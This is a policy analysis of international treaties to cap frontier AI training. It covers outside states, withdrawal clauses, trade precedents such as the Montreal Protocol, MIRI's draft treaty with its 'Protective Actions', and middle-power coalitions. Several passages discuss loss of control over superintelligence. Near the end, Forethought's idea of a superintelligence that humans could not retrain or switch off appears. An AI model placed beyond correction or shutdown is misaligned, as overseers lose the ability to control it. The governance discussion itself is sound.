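Researchers can also move to a state outside the agreement. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful could make a big difference to an outsider's programme. Some would not have to relocate. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company but has its headquarters in London. If the United States stopped its companies from training larger models, its engineers there could look for a British employer that was free to continue.

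Better algorithms would help an outsider with few chips. Suppose it had 1% of the computing power that the cap allowed each party. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, the outsider would match a model trained at the cap after 6.6 years. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, it would take 4.2 years. MIRI's team also expects a state with little compute to need many years to catch up. The time could be much shorter if AI systems did most of the research, or if companies in the party states published their own improvements.

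The remaining problems are economic. Firms outside the agreement would not have to pay for compliance, so they could undercut firms inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave. The parties would also have to pay to watch every outsider, including harmless ones. MIRI's team thinks this would discourage small countries most, since they have less money and fewer intelligence services to share the work.

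### Who could build it?

To build frontier AI, a state outside the agreement would need tens of thousands of chips, skilled engineers, a lot of power and a willingness to displease the United States and China. Few states have all four. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries.

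France has the best-known independent developer, Mistral. The company used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips to train Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would take 96 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than two and a half years to complete one of 10²⁶. Mistral has planned much larger clusters, so the time it needs for a 10²⁶ run will probably fall a lot.

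The data centre sites near Narvik in Norway and in Abu Dhabi are, or are meant to be, big enough for frontier training. But the chips in Abu Dhabi come with American licence conditions, and a country that hosts a large data centre may not have a laboratory that could use it. South Korea, Japan, India and Britain have some of the chips and engineers, but all four depend on the United States for chips or security. It would be strange for any of them to deliberately race both superpowers. One of them is more likely to keep improving its models for commercial reasons and gradually become a problem for the agreement.

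Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state, although the gap appears smaller on some benchmarks. Every other country is further behind, so a third state that trained its own models would probably start at least seven months behind the United States. Seven months is not long if the parties stop and the outsider doesn't. In the model above, where leaving takes four months, the United States would have to start leaving after only three.

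### Models that anyone can download

A state outside the agreement may not need to train its own model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of 25 H100s, or about four standard servers if we include the extra memory needed to run it. Further training to give it new skills could take 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could do in about a month. A monitor looking for large training runs would probably miss both the use of the model and this further training.

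For now, open models are mostly a problem inside a US–China agreement, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. A limit on training would not stop a company from publishing a model it had trained legally. The two governments could agree to restrict publication above a certain level of capability, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

If an outside state published a powerful model, the United States and China could download it. They would lose less of their lead than if the outsider had kept the model secret, so they would have less reason to leave the agreement. But the danger of misuse would be greater, because criminals and other governments would also have the model. An escape clause that let the two parties train larger models would do little to reduce that danger.

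### When should the limits end?

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, examines when the parties to an agreement limiting AI should relax its limits or end it. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that other states have some ability to build frontier AI, but much less. It also assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips, so each complies mainly to protect its reputation. Finally, it assumes that the parties take the danger from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s.

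Finke uses four criteria to compare seven kinds of condition for relaxing the cap. The first is accuracy, which means the condition is met only when the danger has fallen. The second is verifiability, which means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom a party keeps and how well similar rules have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for parties | Precedent |
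|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
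| Rules to be written later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

No single condition works well in every respect, so Finke combines several. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

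The withdrawal clause exists largely because of outside states, and Finke would leave it out if none could realistically build frontier AI. The notice period is based on a hypothetical outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A party that gave notice the day construction began would be free to train when the outsider's data centre was ready. If monitors took two months to notice the site, the outsider would have a two-month head start.

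Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as support for leaving out the clause in a world without capable outsiders. But that treaty let any party end it from 1936 with two years' notice, as Japan did, so it is better evidence for a long notice period than for having no exit.

Even without a withdrawal clause, a treaty might not keep a worried party in. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's rise is a likely example. But the rule applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. If they had discussed an outsider's rise during negotiations, they would find it hard to claim later that it was unforeseen.

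MIRI's proposal would make leaving much harder. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face penalties if it then tried to build superintelligence. A technical body could change the training limits immediately if developments outside the agreement created a security risk. The change would last 30 days unless the member states' council objected.

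The two proposals differ partly because they address different dangers. If the main danger is falling behind a rival, a party gains something by leaving the agreement to catch up. MIRI's team believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, a party that responds to an outsider by racing only adds a second source of the same danger.

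### Would an escape clause cause false alarms?

A party can misuse a clause that depends on its own opinion. In 1936 Britain's worry about submarines in Europe gave the United States and Japan a legal basis for keeping more ships in the Pacific. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause on "extraordinary events", and George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Those were real concerns, but many American officials had wanted out of the treaty for years.

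Honest mistakes are also likely, because serious violations would be rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that an outsider is secretly training a model above the cap. Monitors would detect a real project 90% of the time, but they would also raise an alarm in 10% of the years when there was no project. The chance that an alarm was correct would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32$$

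About two in three alarms would be false. If the parties required a second, independent check of the same quality to confirm each alarm, the chance that a confirmed alarm was correct would rise to 81%. Two checks that relied on the same leaked document or satellite image would help much less.

Three months of consultation was short compared with the years needed to build a battleship, but if the parties to an AI agreement took that long to check, an outsider with 100,000 chips could finish three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in the meantime. The parties could shorten the delay by letting each other prepare for a run during the consultation, for example by assembling chips and data, but not start training. This would need close monitoring, because preparations for a permitted run look much like preparations for a secret one.

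Even so, a narrow clause is probably better than none. Without one, a frightened party can only cheat or leave, and either would end the limits for everyone. Article 25 gave the naval powers a third choice, and they kept a common limit even though the United States had at first refused any limit. An AI agreement could improve on Article 25 by setting the response in advance. If monitors confirmed that an outsider had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap might rise only to that figure.

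The United States and China would also have to decide in advance which outside states' training runs would trigger a response. A run in Britain or Japan would worry Beijing more than Washington, while a Russian run might worry Washington more. If the cap rose for both parties whenever any outsider exceeded it, either could gain by secretly helping a friendly state exceed it. They could reduce that temptation by treating such help as a breach, but would then need to find out who had supplied the chips, money and engineers.

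## How can an agreement bring in or contain the states that stay out?

An escape clause helps the United States and China only once an outside state is building frontier AI. They could act earlier by giving that state a reason to join or by limiting its supply of chips. The treaties on ozone and chemical weapons are useful precedents because both restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

### Trade rules in the Montreal Protocol

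The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. A country outside the agreement could have kept making CFCs and taken customers from factories that closed elsewhere. Economists call this shift of production "leakage".

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states outside the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original text, which required parties to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989. Developing countries in the treaty also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993, and an amendment extended that ban to every party. Further rules covered imports of products containing the chemicals.

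The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Experts judged this impracticable, so the parties never adopted the ban (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

Under the amended Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which UNEP also publishes, a non-party can keep trading if the parties find that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. This suits a government like Taiwan's, which cannot join United Nations treaties. But a state cannot avoid the trade rules by joining the Protocol and rejecting a later amendment, because it then counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment covers.

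Twenty-four countries signed the Protocol in 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by September 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged. Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main incentive to join, and says the threat of restrictions changed behaviour without anyone having to carry it out.

Financial help is a rival explanation for why states joined. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover poorer countries' costs of complying. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India had held out for financial help and joined soon after the parties agreed to provide it. But the ban on imports from non-parties also began in 1990, so the timing doesn't show how much each mattered. Barrett adds that ozone loss harmed every country and that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs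 were also the best placed to sell the replacements.

Membership figures alone are weak evidence that trade threats bring countries into an agreement. Almost every country joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992 without any threat to its trade, because, as Barrett points out, the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol required all its members to eventually give up the same chemicals, and countries still joined. Its trade rules probably explain some of that, and may better explain why no country tried to become the world's remaining supplier of CFCs.

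### Why joining can tip

Each new member made it more costly to stay out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* summarises Barrett's argument that the refrigerant market open to non-parties shrank as others joined, until a critical mass of members almost forced the rest to join.

A simple model shows why there has to be a critical mass. Suppose joining costs a country *c*, and losing one trading partner in the restricted goods costs it *g*. Of *N* other countries, *k* have already joined. If the country stays out, it loses its trade with the *k* members. If it joins, it pays *c* and loses its trade with the *N* − *k* outsiders. Joining is better when

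$$c + g(N-k) \le gk, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge \frac{N}{2} + \frac{c}{2g}$$

With 100 other countries, *g* = 1 and *c* = 20, a country should join once 60 others have. If fewer have joined, it is better off outside, and existing members have a reason to leave. A fund that pays half the cost of joining lowers the threshold from 60 to 55. If *c* is more than 100, a country is better off outside however many others join.

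The Montreal Protocol dealt with the problem of going first by setting a minimum level of participation. It could not enter into force until at least 11 states had ratified it and together they accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

An AI agreement depends more on which countries join than on how many, because some are much more important trading partners than others. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all refused to sell advanced chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, a country that stayed out would be at a disadvantage even if 180 others stayed out too. But if Taiwan kept selling, the other five could put much less pressure on outsiders.

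Barrett also warns that threats tend to become less credible as they become more severe, and that using trade to enforce an unfair agreement may only provoke retaliation. The threat in the Montreal Protocol was credible because carrying it out protected the parties' own industries. If parties to an AI agreement refused to sell chips to an outsider, Nvidia and TSMC would lose customers, but the outsider would find it harder to overtake the parties, so the parties would have a similar reason to carry out the threat.

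### Chemicals with two uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to restrict chemicals that also have ordinary uses, as AI chips do. It opened for signature in January 1993 and sorts chemicals into three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with little peaceful use. Parties may transfer small amounts to each other for purposes such as medical research, but none to non-parties.
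- Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. For the first three years parties could sell such chemicals to a non-party that supplied an end-use certificate. Since April 2000 they have not been allowed to trade in them with non-parties at all.
- Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that industry uses in large quantities to make plastics. Exports to non-parties still need an end-use certificate, in which the buyer's government states who will use the chemical, for what, and that nobody will pass it on.

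The convention had 87 parties when it entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 now. The clearest sign that the trade rules mattered is that American chemical companies lobbied for the convention, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it five days before it took effect. Senators also had security reasons, but the industry's support made it harder to present the convention as bad for business.

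The trade rules did not bring in the states that most wanted to keep the option of chemical weapons. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria stayed out for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began. It joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Russia, Syria's ally, was also pressing it to give up its chemical weapons. A government that wants frontier AI mainly to defend itself may be just as hard to persuade with trade restrictions.

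### What MIRI's draft would do to non-parties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the most detailed plan for dealing with outsiders to an AI agreement. Their draft for MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and decides by consensus. Its limits are far below the scale of current frontier training:

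| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

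Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The main reward for joining is access to AI hardware. Under Article VI, parties can normally buy AI chips from each other, while sales to non-parties are subject to a "presumption of denial". The article also bars parties from selling non-parties other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes unless the agreement's technical body authorises the sale. That would cover the processors in phones and many cars, so an outsider could have trouble buying ordinary electronics. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members get time on supervised computing clusters, and that richer members give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring.

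An outsider would still have the chips it already owned. MIRI's team expects them to wear out or become obsolete, but if 5% failed each year, 77% would still work after five years.

MIRI's team also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-parties to protect firms that pay for compliance. The draft's articles do not specifically provide for such a ban. A government could stop its banks and cloud companies from buying a foreign service, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading a free model.

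Article VIII bars parties from funding, teaching, hosting, equipping or publishing prohibited research anywhere. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country must stop its part of the work. This could make it harder for a state outside the agreement to recruit American or Chinese experts, though it would not affect that state's own citizens working at home.

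Article X of the draft encourages but does not require parties to look for dangerous AI projects in non-party countries. The technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Non-parties would not share the parties' duty to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, so the parties would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, if credible evidence shows they are trying to build superintelligence or are about to. Except in emergencies, parties should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to disable hardware. They must publicly explain the action and stop once the threat has ended. They may not use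 the action to take territory or change a government.

The case for using force could rest on slight evidence. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Mistral's cluster of 3,000 chips in France could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about ten days while training a model much weaker than today's best. The draft therefore treats ordinary commercial training as evidence of an extreme threat, although force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

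### Would force be legal?

Most of the draft's milder measures don't need an outsider's consent. Governments may generally share satellite images with partners, restrict what their own citizens do abroad and refuse to sell chips, although trade agreements limit some of this. But Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. If France stayed outside the agreement, the Vienna Convention's rule on third states means that this restriction could not bind it unless it accepted the restriction in writing.

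Military action also conflicts with the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The two main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Two countries cannot create another exception by agreement, because Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in any other treaty.

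Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive too quickly for states to wait for an attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from a US–British dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might one day lead to a dangerous model would be unlikely to meet that test. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

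The draft would treat outsiders more harshly than the nuclear regime has. Its precedents include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states use force to stop weapons programmes, but Iran and Iraq had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq was also under binding Security Council resolutions. No coalition used force to stop India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, from building nuclear weapons.

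MIRI's *Summary* defends Article XII by arguing that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them alternatives to try first. Scher and colleagues add that stating the consequences openly would deter more projects and make abuse easier to recognise. *The Coalition* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) compares the pact to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. In its view, the members are fighting a common threat and accept the same ban themselves. The team admits that people could reasonably object that this threat is not as clear or external as a hostile army.

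That objection matters because the Axis powers had already attacked, whereas a third country training a model would have attacked no one, and its government might sincerely believe the model was safe. The evidence might also be wrong, since false alarms could outnumber real ones. An air strike is much harder to reverse than a higher training cap.

The draft's safeguards are weakest against its two most powerful members. The Executive Council reviews each Protective Action, but it can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Other parties promise not to retaliate for a permitted strike, but the country under attack makes no such promise. Some of the states best able to build AI, including Britain, France and India, have nuclear weapons.

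The UN Security Council could lawfully order a state to stop a project even if that state had not joined the AI agreement, because UN members have already agreed to carry out the Council's binding decisions. In 2004 it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The United States and China would need nine votes, including their own, and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. This could work against a small country but not against those three, which could veto any action against themselves.

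Threats of force could also make the agreement harder to enlarge. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. A country that signed after hearing that its data centres might be bombed could later argue that it had never validly agreed.

If the MIRI team is right about extinction, a government might reasonably decide that stopping the project matters more than the legal objections. But that is an argument for breaking the law in an emergency, and it requires much better evidence than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip restrictions do not depend on this argument, and the parties could adopt them without authorising military attacks.

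### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder way to pressure outsiders. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies, that adopt and enforce adequate AI rules. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so laboratories would not have to admit foreign inspectors.

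Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards, and can stop airlines from operating in the United States if their government does not. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the international minimum.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries should have to apply the trade restrictions themselves to stay certified. Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires several governments to act together when each would prefer to leave it to the others. Under this rule, the punishment would start by default, and governments would have to work together to prevent it. But if a key market left, others might follow, and the system could lose its automatic penalties or collapse.

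This design respects states' consent more than MIRI's does. An uncertified country would lose customers and suppliers, but it would take on no new duties and face no military threat. But the design does less to stop a determined state. It also covers only civilian AI, so a government could build a dangerous model in a military programme without losing its certificate.

The import rule would be hard to apply for the same reason that the Montreal parties gave up on restricting products made with CFCs. A customs officer can identify a robot that contains a foreign model, but cannot tell whether an engineer used that model to design a car. Restricting AI services and chips would be more practical than restricting everything AI helped to make.

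As of December 2026, the proposed organisation does not exist. Harack, one of its designers, was still presenting the idea in 2024 in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, and later work has developed parts of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency whose auditors might eventually test systems inside data centres. Other work focuses on certifying companies and products. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends combining a check on how a company manages AI with a check on the product, and says firms value certification partly because it makes foreign markets easier to enter.

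*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly by whether their accreditation bodies belong to an international recognition arrangement and whether their compliance or market-access reviews cover AI services from abroad. Parts of a system for certifying countries are therefore developing, but no group of governments has agreed to cut off trade with a country that fails certification.

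### Who gets frozen out?

India has consistently argued that AI governance must not be used to freeze the capability gap between countries, according to The Tribune. It made a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers.

MIRI's draft would give India good reasons to object, even though the limits on training are formally the same for everyone. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, most of them American or Chinese. The owners could keep using these models, while an Indian company could not train an equivalent. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any Indian training run above 10²² FLOP. Even if India joined, it would need both governments' consent to buy chipmaking machines. The two governments could also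 amend the agreement without India's vote.

A race might leave India further behind than a freeze would, since the United States and China already have most of the world's AI computing power. But under a freeze, India would have to trust those two countries to share the benefits and eventually lift the limits. The Montreal Protocol required less of poorer countries. It gave them more time and paid their costs, and the rich countries gave up the same chemicals, so the early producers kept no permanent right to make something that others could not.

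An AI agreement could copy some of this by guaranteeing members computing time and access to the existing models, with funding that did not depend on annual voluntary contributions from the United States and China. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier AI seats on their proposed organisation's board. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council grow, but it does not guarantee other states a seat. Without a say in decisions, India could reasonably expect its access to last only as long as the United States and China found it convenient.

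## Could a coalition of middle powers make the United States and China accept limits?

MIRI's draft cannot start without the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, proposes that middle powers form their own coalition if those two refuse. The coalition would use trade restrictions, sanctions and, in extreme cases, force to push both superpowers into accepting limits.

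### Why middle powers might act together

The argument begins with the claim that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence, which is hard to dispute. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme for large AI computing centres has up to €10 billion of public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion from investors.

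The next claim is that middle powers lose no matter who wins the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper by the same team, predicts that an unrestrained race would end in one of three ways: one superpower gains enough power to defeat everyone else, humanity loses control of AI, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

A middle power could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the companion paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to go well, the superpower has to win the AI race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect the middle power's independence. If it had a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of managing each of the other three, the strategy would succeed only about 26% of the time.

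This pessimism depends on AI taking over most AI research. If the best system also makes the fastest improvements, a small lead keeps growing. But rivals can copy published methods or steal a model's weights, and the leader may run short of chips or electricity. Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones, though that gap formed while people still did much of the research. According to the companion paper, its predictions are weaker if progress stalls before AI takes over most of the research, but middle powers would still lose diplomatic influence if American and Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

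### How the coalition would apply pressure

The coalition would work alongside a verification scheme, such as Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues. A superpower could end the pressure by joining and accepting the scheme's limits. Until then, the pressure would increase in stages:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
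2. If a non-member pursues more dangerous research, members tighten the export controls and sanction particular targets.
3. Further breaches lead to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members claim a right to attack the project in self-defence.

Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would all act together. A superpower would know what to avoid and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* suggests a similar coalition for France, Britain and the EU, but recommends thresholds that are ambiguous yet justifiable. Ambiguity makes it riskier to approach a threshold, but gives members more to argue about when someone may have crossed it. Clear thresholds seem better for a large coalition.

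The trade restrictions would hurt members from the start. Neither superpower would have joined yet, so a strict import rule would cut members off from every leading AI model.

According to the proposal, the coalition would gain strength as it grew. If China joined, the United States would lose trade with China as well as with the middle powers. Either superpower could therefore do the other serious damage by joining and leaving it isolated.

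But when one superpower stops racing, the other is also more likely to win. Suppose the United States values winning at 100 and has an even chance against China, so racing is worth 50. Coalition sanctions subtract 30, which leaves 20. If China joins the coalition, the sanctions subtract 60, but the American chance of winning rises to 90%. Racing is then worth 90 minus 60, or 30, so China's decision makes holding out more attractive to the United States.

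The proposal can avoid this result if isolation is harmful enough, or if the US government also fears losing control of AI. China could protect itself by promising to join only when the United States did, but the outcome would again depend on a bargain between the superpowers, which the coalition was supposed to make unnecessary.

The claim to self-defence is the least credible part of the plan, which treats extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. MIRI's draft also allows force as a last resort, but its coalition would include both superpowers, whereas in this plan middle powers would be threatening them. The legal objections to MIRI's draft apply here too, and the United States and China could veto any Security Council authorisation. Some possible coalition members have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat over a training run would be hard to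 define and impossible to carry out gradually.

### Who could reach the threshold?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on what makes a country a middle power. The proposal's start condition uses only GDP and population, and the agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's total of each. Before then, governments can show they are willing to take part without paying for sanctions or provoking a superpower with them.

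The table uses rounded estimates for 2025, when world GDP was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates and the world's population was about 8.2 billion. The 20 countries are those listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 18% | 5% | No |
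| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| 20 countries that signed the call | 15% | 6% | No |
| The 20 and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | GDP only |
| The 20 and India | 19% | 24% | Population only |

The EU and India would also pass if GDP were adjusted for price differences, which lowers Europe's share and raises India's. Without India, even the whole EU and the call's other signatories would need about four more very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

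India is nearly indispensable to the coalition, but it has consistently argued against rules that freeze the gap in AI capability. The coalition would at least put pressure on the United States and China first, but India would eventually have to accept the same verification scheme and would probably remain behind both countries.

The 20 signatories are not yet likely members either. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that their statement does not outright suggest a slowdown. They risked little by signing it, whereas joining this coalition could start a trade war with their largest trading partners. The EU would also need all 27 member governments to agree to sanctions, and France at first opposed even joining the American supply-chain group Pax Silica.

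Reaching the 20% population threshold would not guarantee much control over AI chips. The EU and India would bring in ASML's machines but not Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory or Japan's materials. MIRI argues that a coalition can work without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A start condition that required particular suppliers would better test whether this coalition could hurt a superpower than one based on population.

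### Can it hold together?

The United States could deal with each member of the coalition separately. It could offer Japan a trade deal, threaten to withdraw troops from Germany and give a third country priority for new chips. Even if members shared the losses from retaliation, each would gain by accepting a good offer while the others kept pressing for limits.

One of the proposal's designers has conceded that the first version did not deal with this problem, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. These would discourage members from leaving, but they would also make governments more cautious about joining. The designer's more basic answer is that members must be deeply convinced that superintelligence threatens them. A country is hard to buy off if its leaders believe that even the best outcome would leave it at the mercy of a superpower.

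Governments do not share that conviction today. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe three views among experts that would lead governments to very different policies:

- The dominance doctrine expects the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all others. A government that believes this might join the coalition, but it might also hurry to support the likely winner.
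- The extinction doctrine expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence. This is the strongest reason to join, because an alliance with the winner would give no protection.
- The replacement doctrine expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. A government with this view would have little reason to accept an embargo.

Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge across these views. Governments may do the same by signing statements about extinction while negotiating for better access to American models. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call, but according to Chatham House it has given up on full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. This bargain is sensible for a rich country with plenty of energy, but it would be harder to keep if the country joined an embargo against the United States.

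Even middle-power initiatives with much smaller demands have lost superpower support. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce statements without binding limits. Both superpowers endorsed the first statement in 2023, only the United States endorsed the second in 2024, and neither endorsed the third (RSIS, 2026). By late February 2026, 40 states had endorsed the third, compared with more than 60 for the second. The summits involved no threat of penalties, so we cannot tell from them whether penalties would work.

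Timing may be the most serious problem. Critics argue that if American or Chinese leaders expect superintelligence within two to five years, they will accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive victory. The same designer agrees that this is reasonable and says it is why the plan includes self-defence. The designer thinks economic measures could still slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent, and that the deterrent would have a good chance of working.

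Cutting off chips could delay a superpower somewhat, since it would halve the country's expected computing power after about a year. But it's difficult to see how the coalition would then deter a nuclear superpower that had already accepted economic isolation. The plan is much more plausible as early economic pressure, while governments are still unsure how much they will gain from AI, than as a last-minute way to stop a race.

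### Helping the United States win

Forethought advises almost the opposite, that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other democratic middle powers should help the United States beat China. In return, they would get the same commercial access to AI as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought thinks the United States needs this help, even though it expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the country could by default become economically dominant, perhaps producing 99% of the world's output.

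Access to AI models might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. A model becomes valuable when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and business relationships, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of those assets.

The middle powers would need a way to hold the United States to the deal. Forethought suggests that they build secure data centres for American developers, buy shares in the companies and keep open a real option of supplying China with chips and chipmaking equipment. Later they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

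Access is currently a weak guarantee. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A kill switch would be a stronger guarantee, but the United States would have to give foreign governments the means to destroy some of its most valuable property.

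Forethought's back-up is to insist that superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. The United States could still become far richer than its allies, but it could not conquer them. For the restriction to be binding, Americans would have to lose the ability to retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Forethought admits that this might seem insane to the United States. It also compares verification to working out who would win a civil war, because inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could overpower the restricted system.

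This strategy would probably speed up American development at first. Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause or slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, but it expects that Washington might refuse if American leaders think the danger of losing control is low. Forethought also treats a pause as temporary, since it thinks someone will eventually build superintelligence. Allies that had supplied chips and data centres would have more to withdraw than countries with no role in the American programme, but they would be making their demand late, when the United States needed them less.

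### Keeping other options open

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty" over either confrontation or complete dependence. Middle powers would share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each country controls how it uses the results. They would keep buying American services and using open Chinese models, but could switch if a supplier cut them off.

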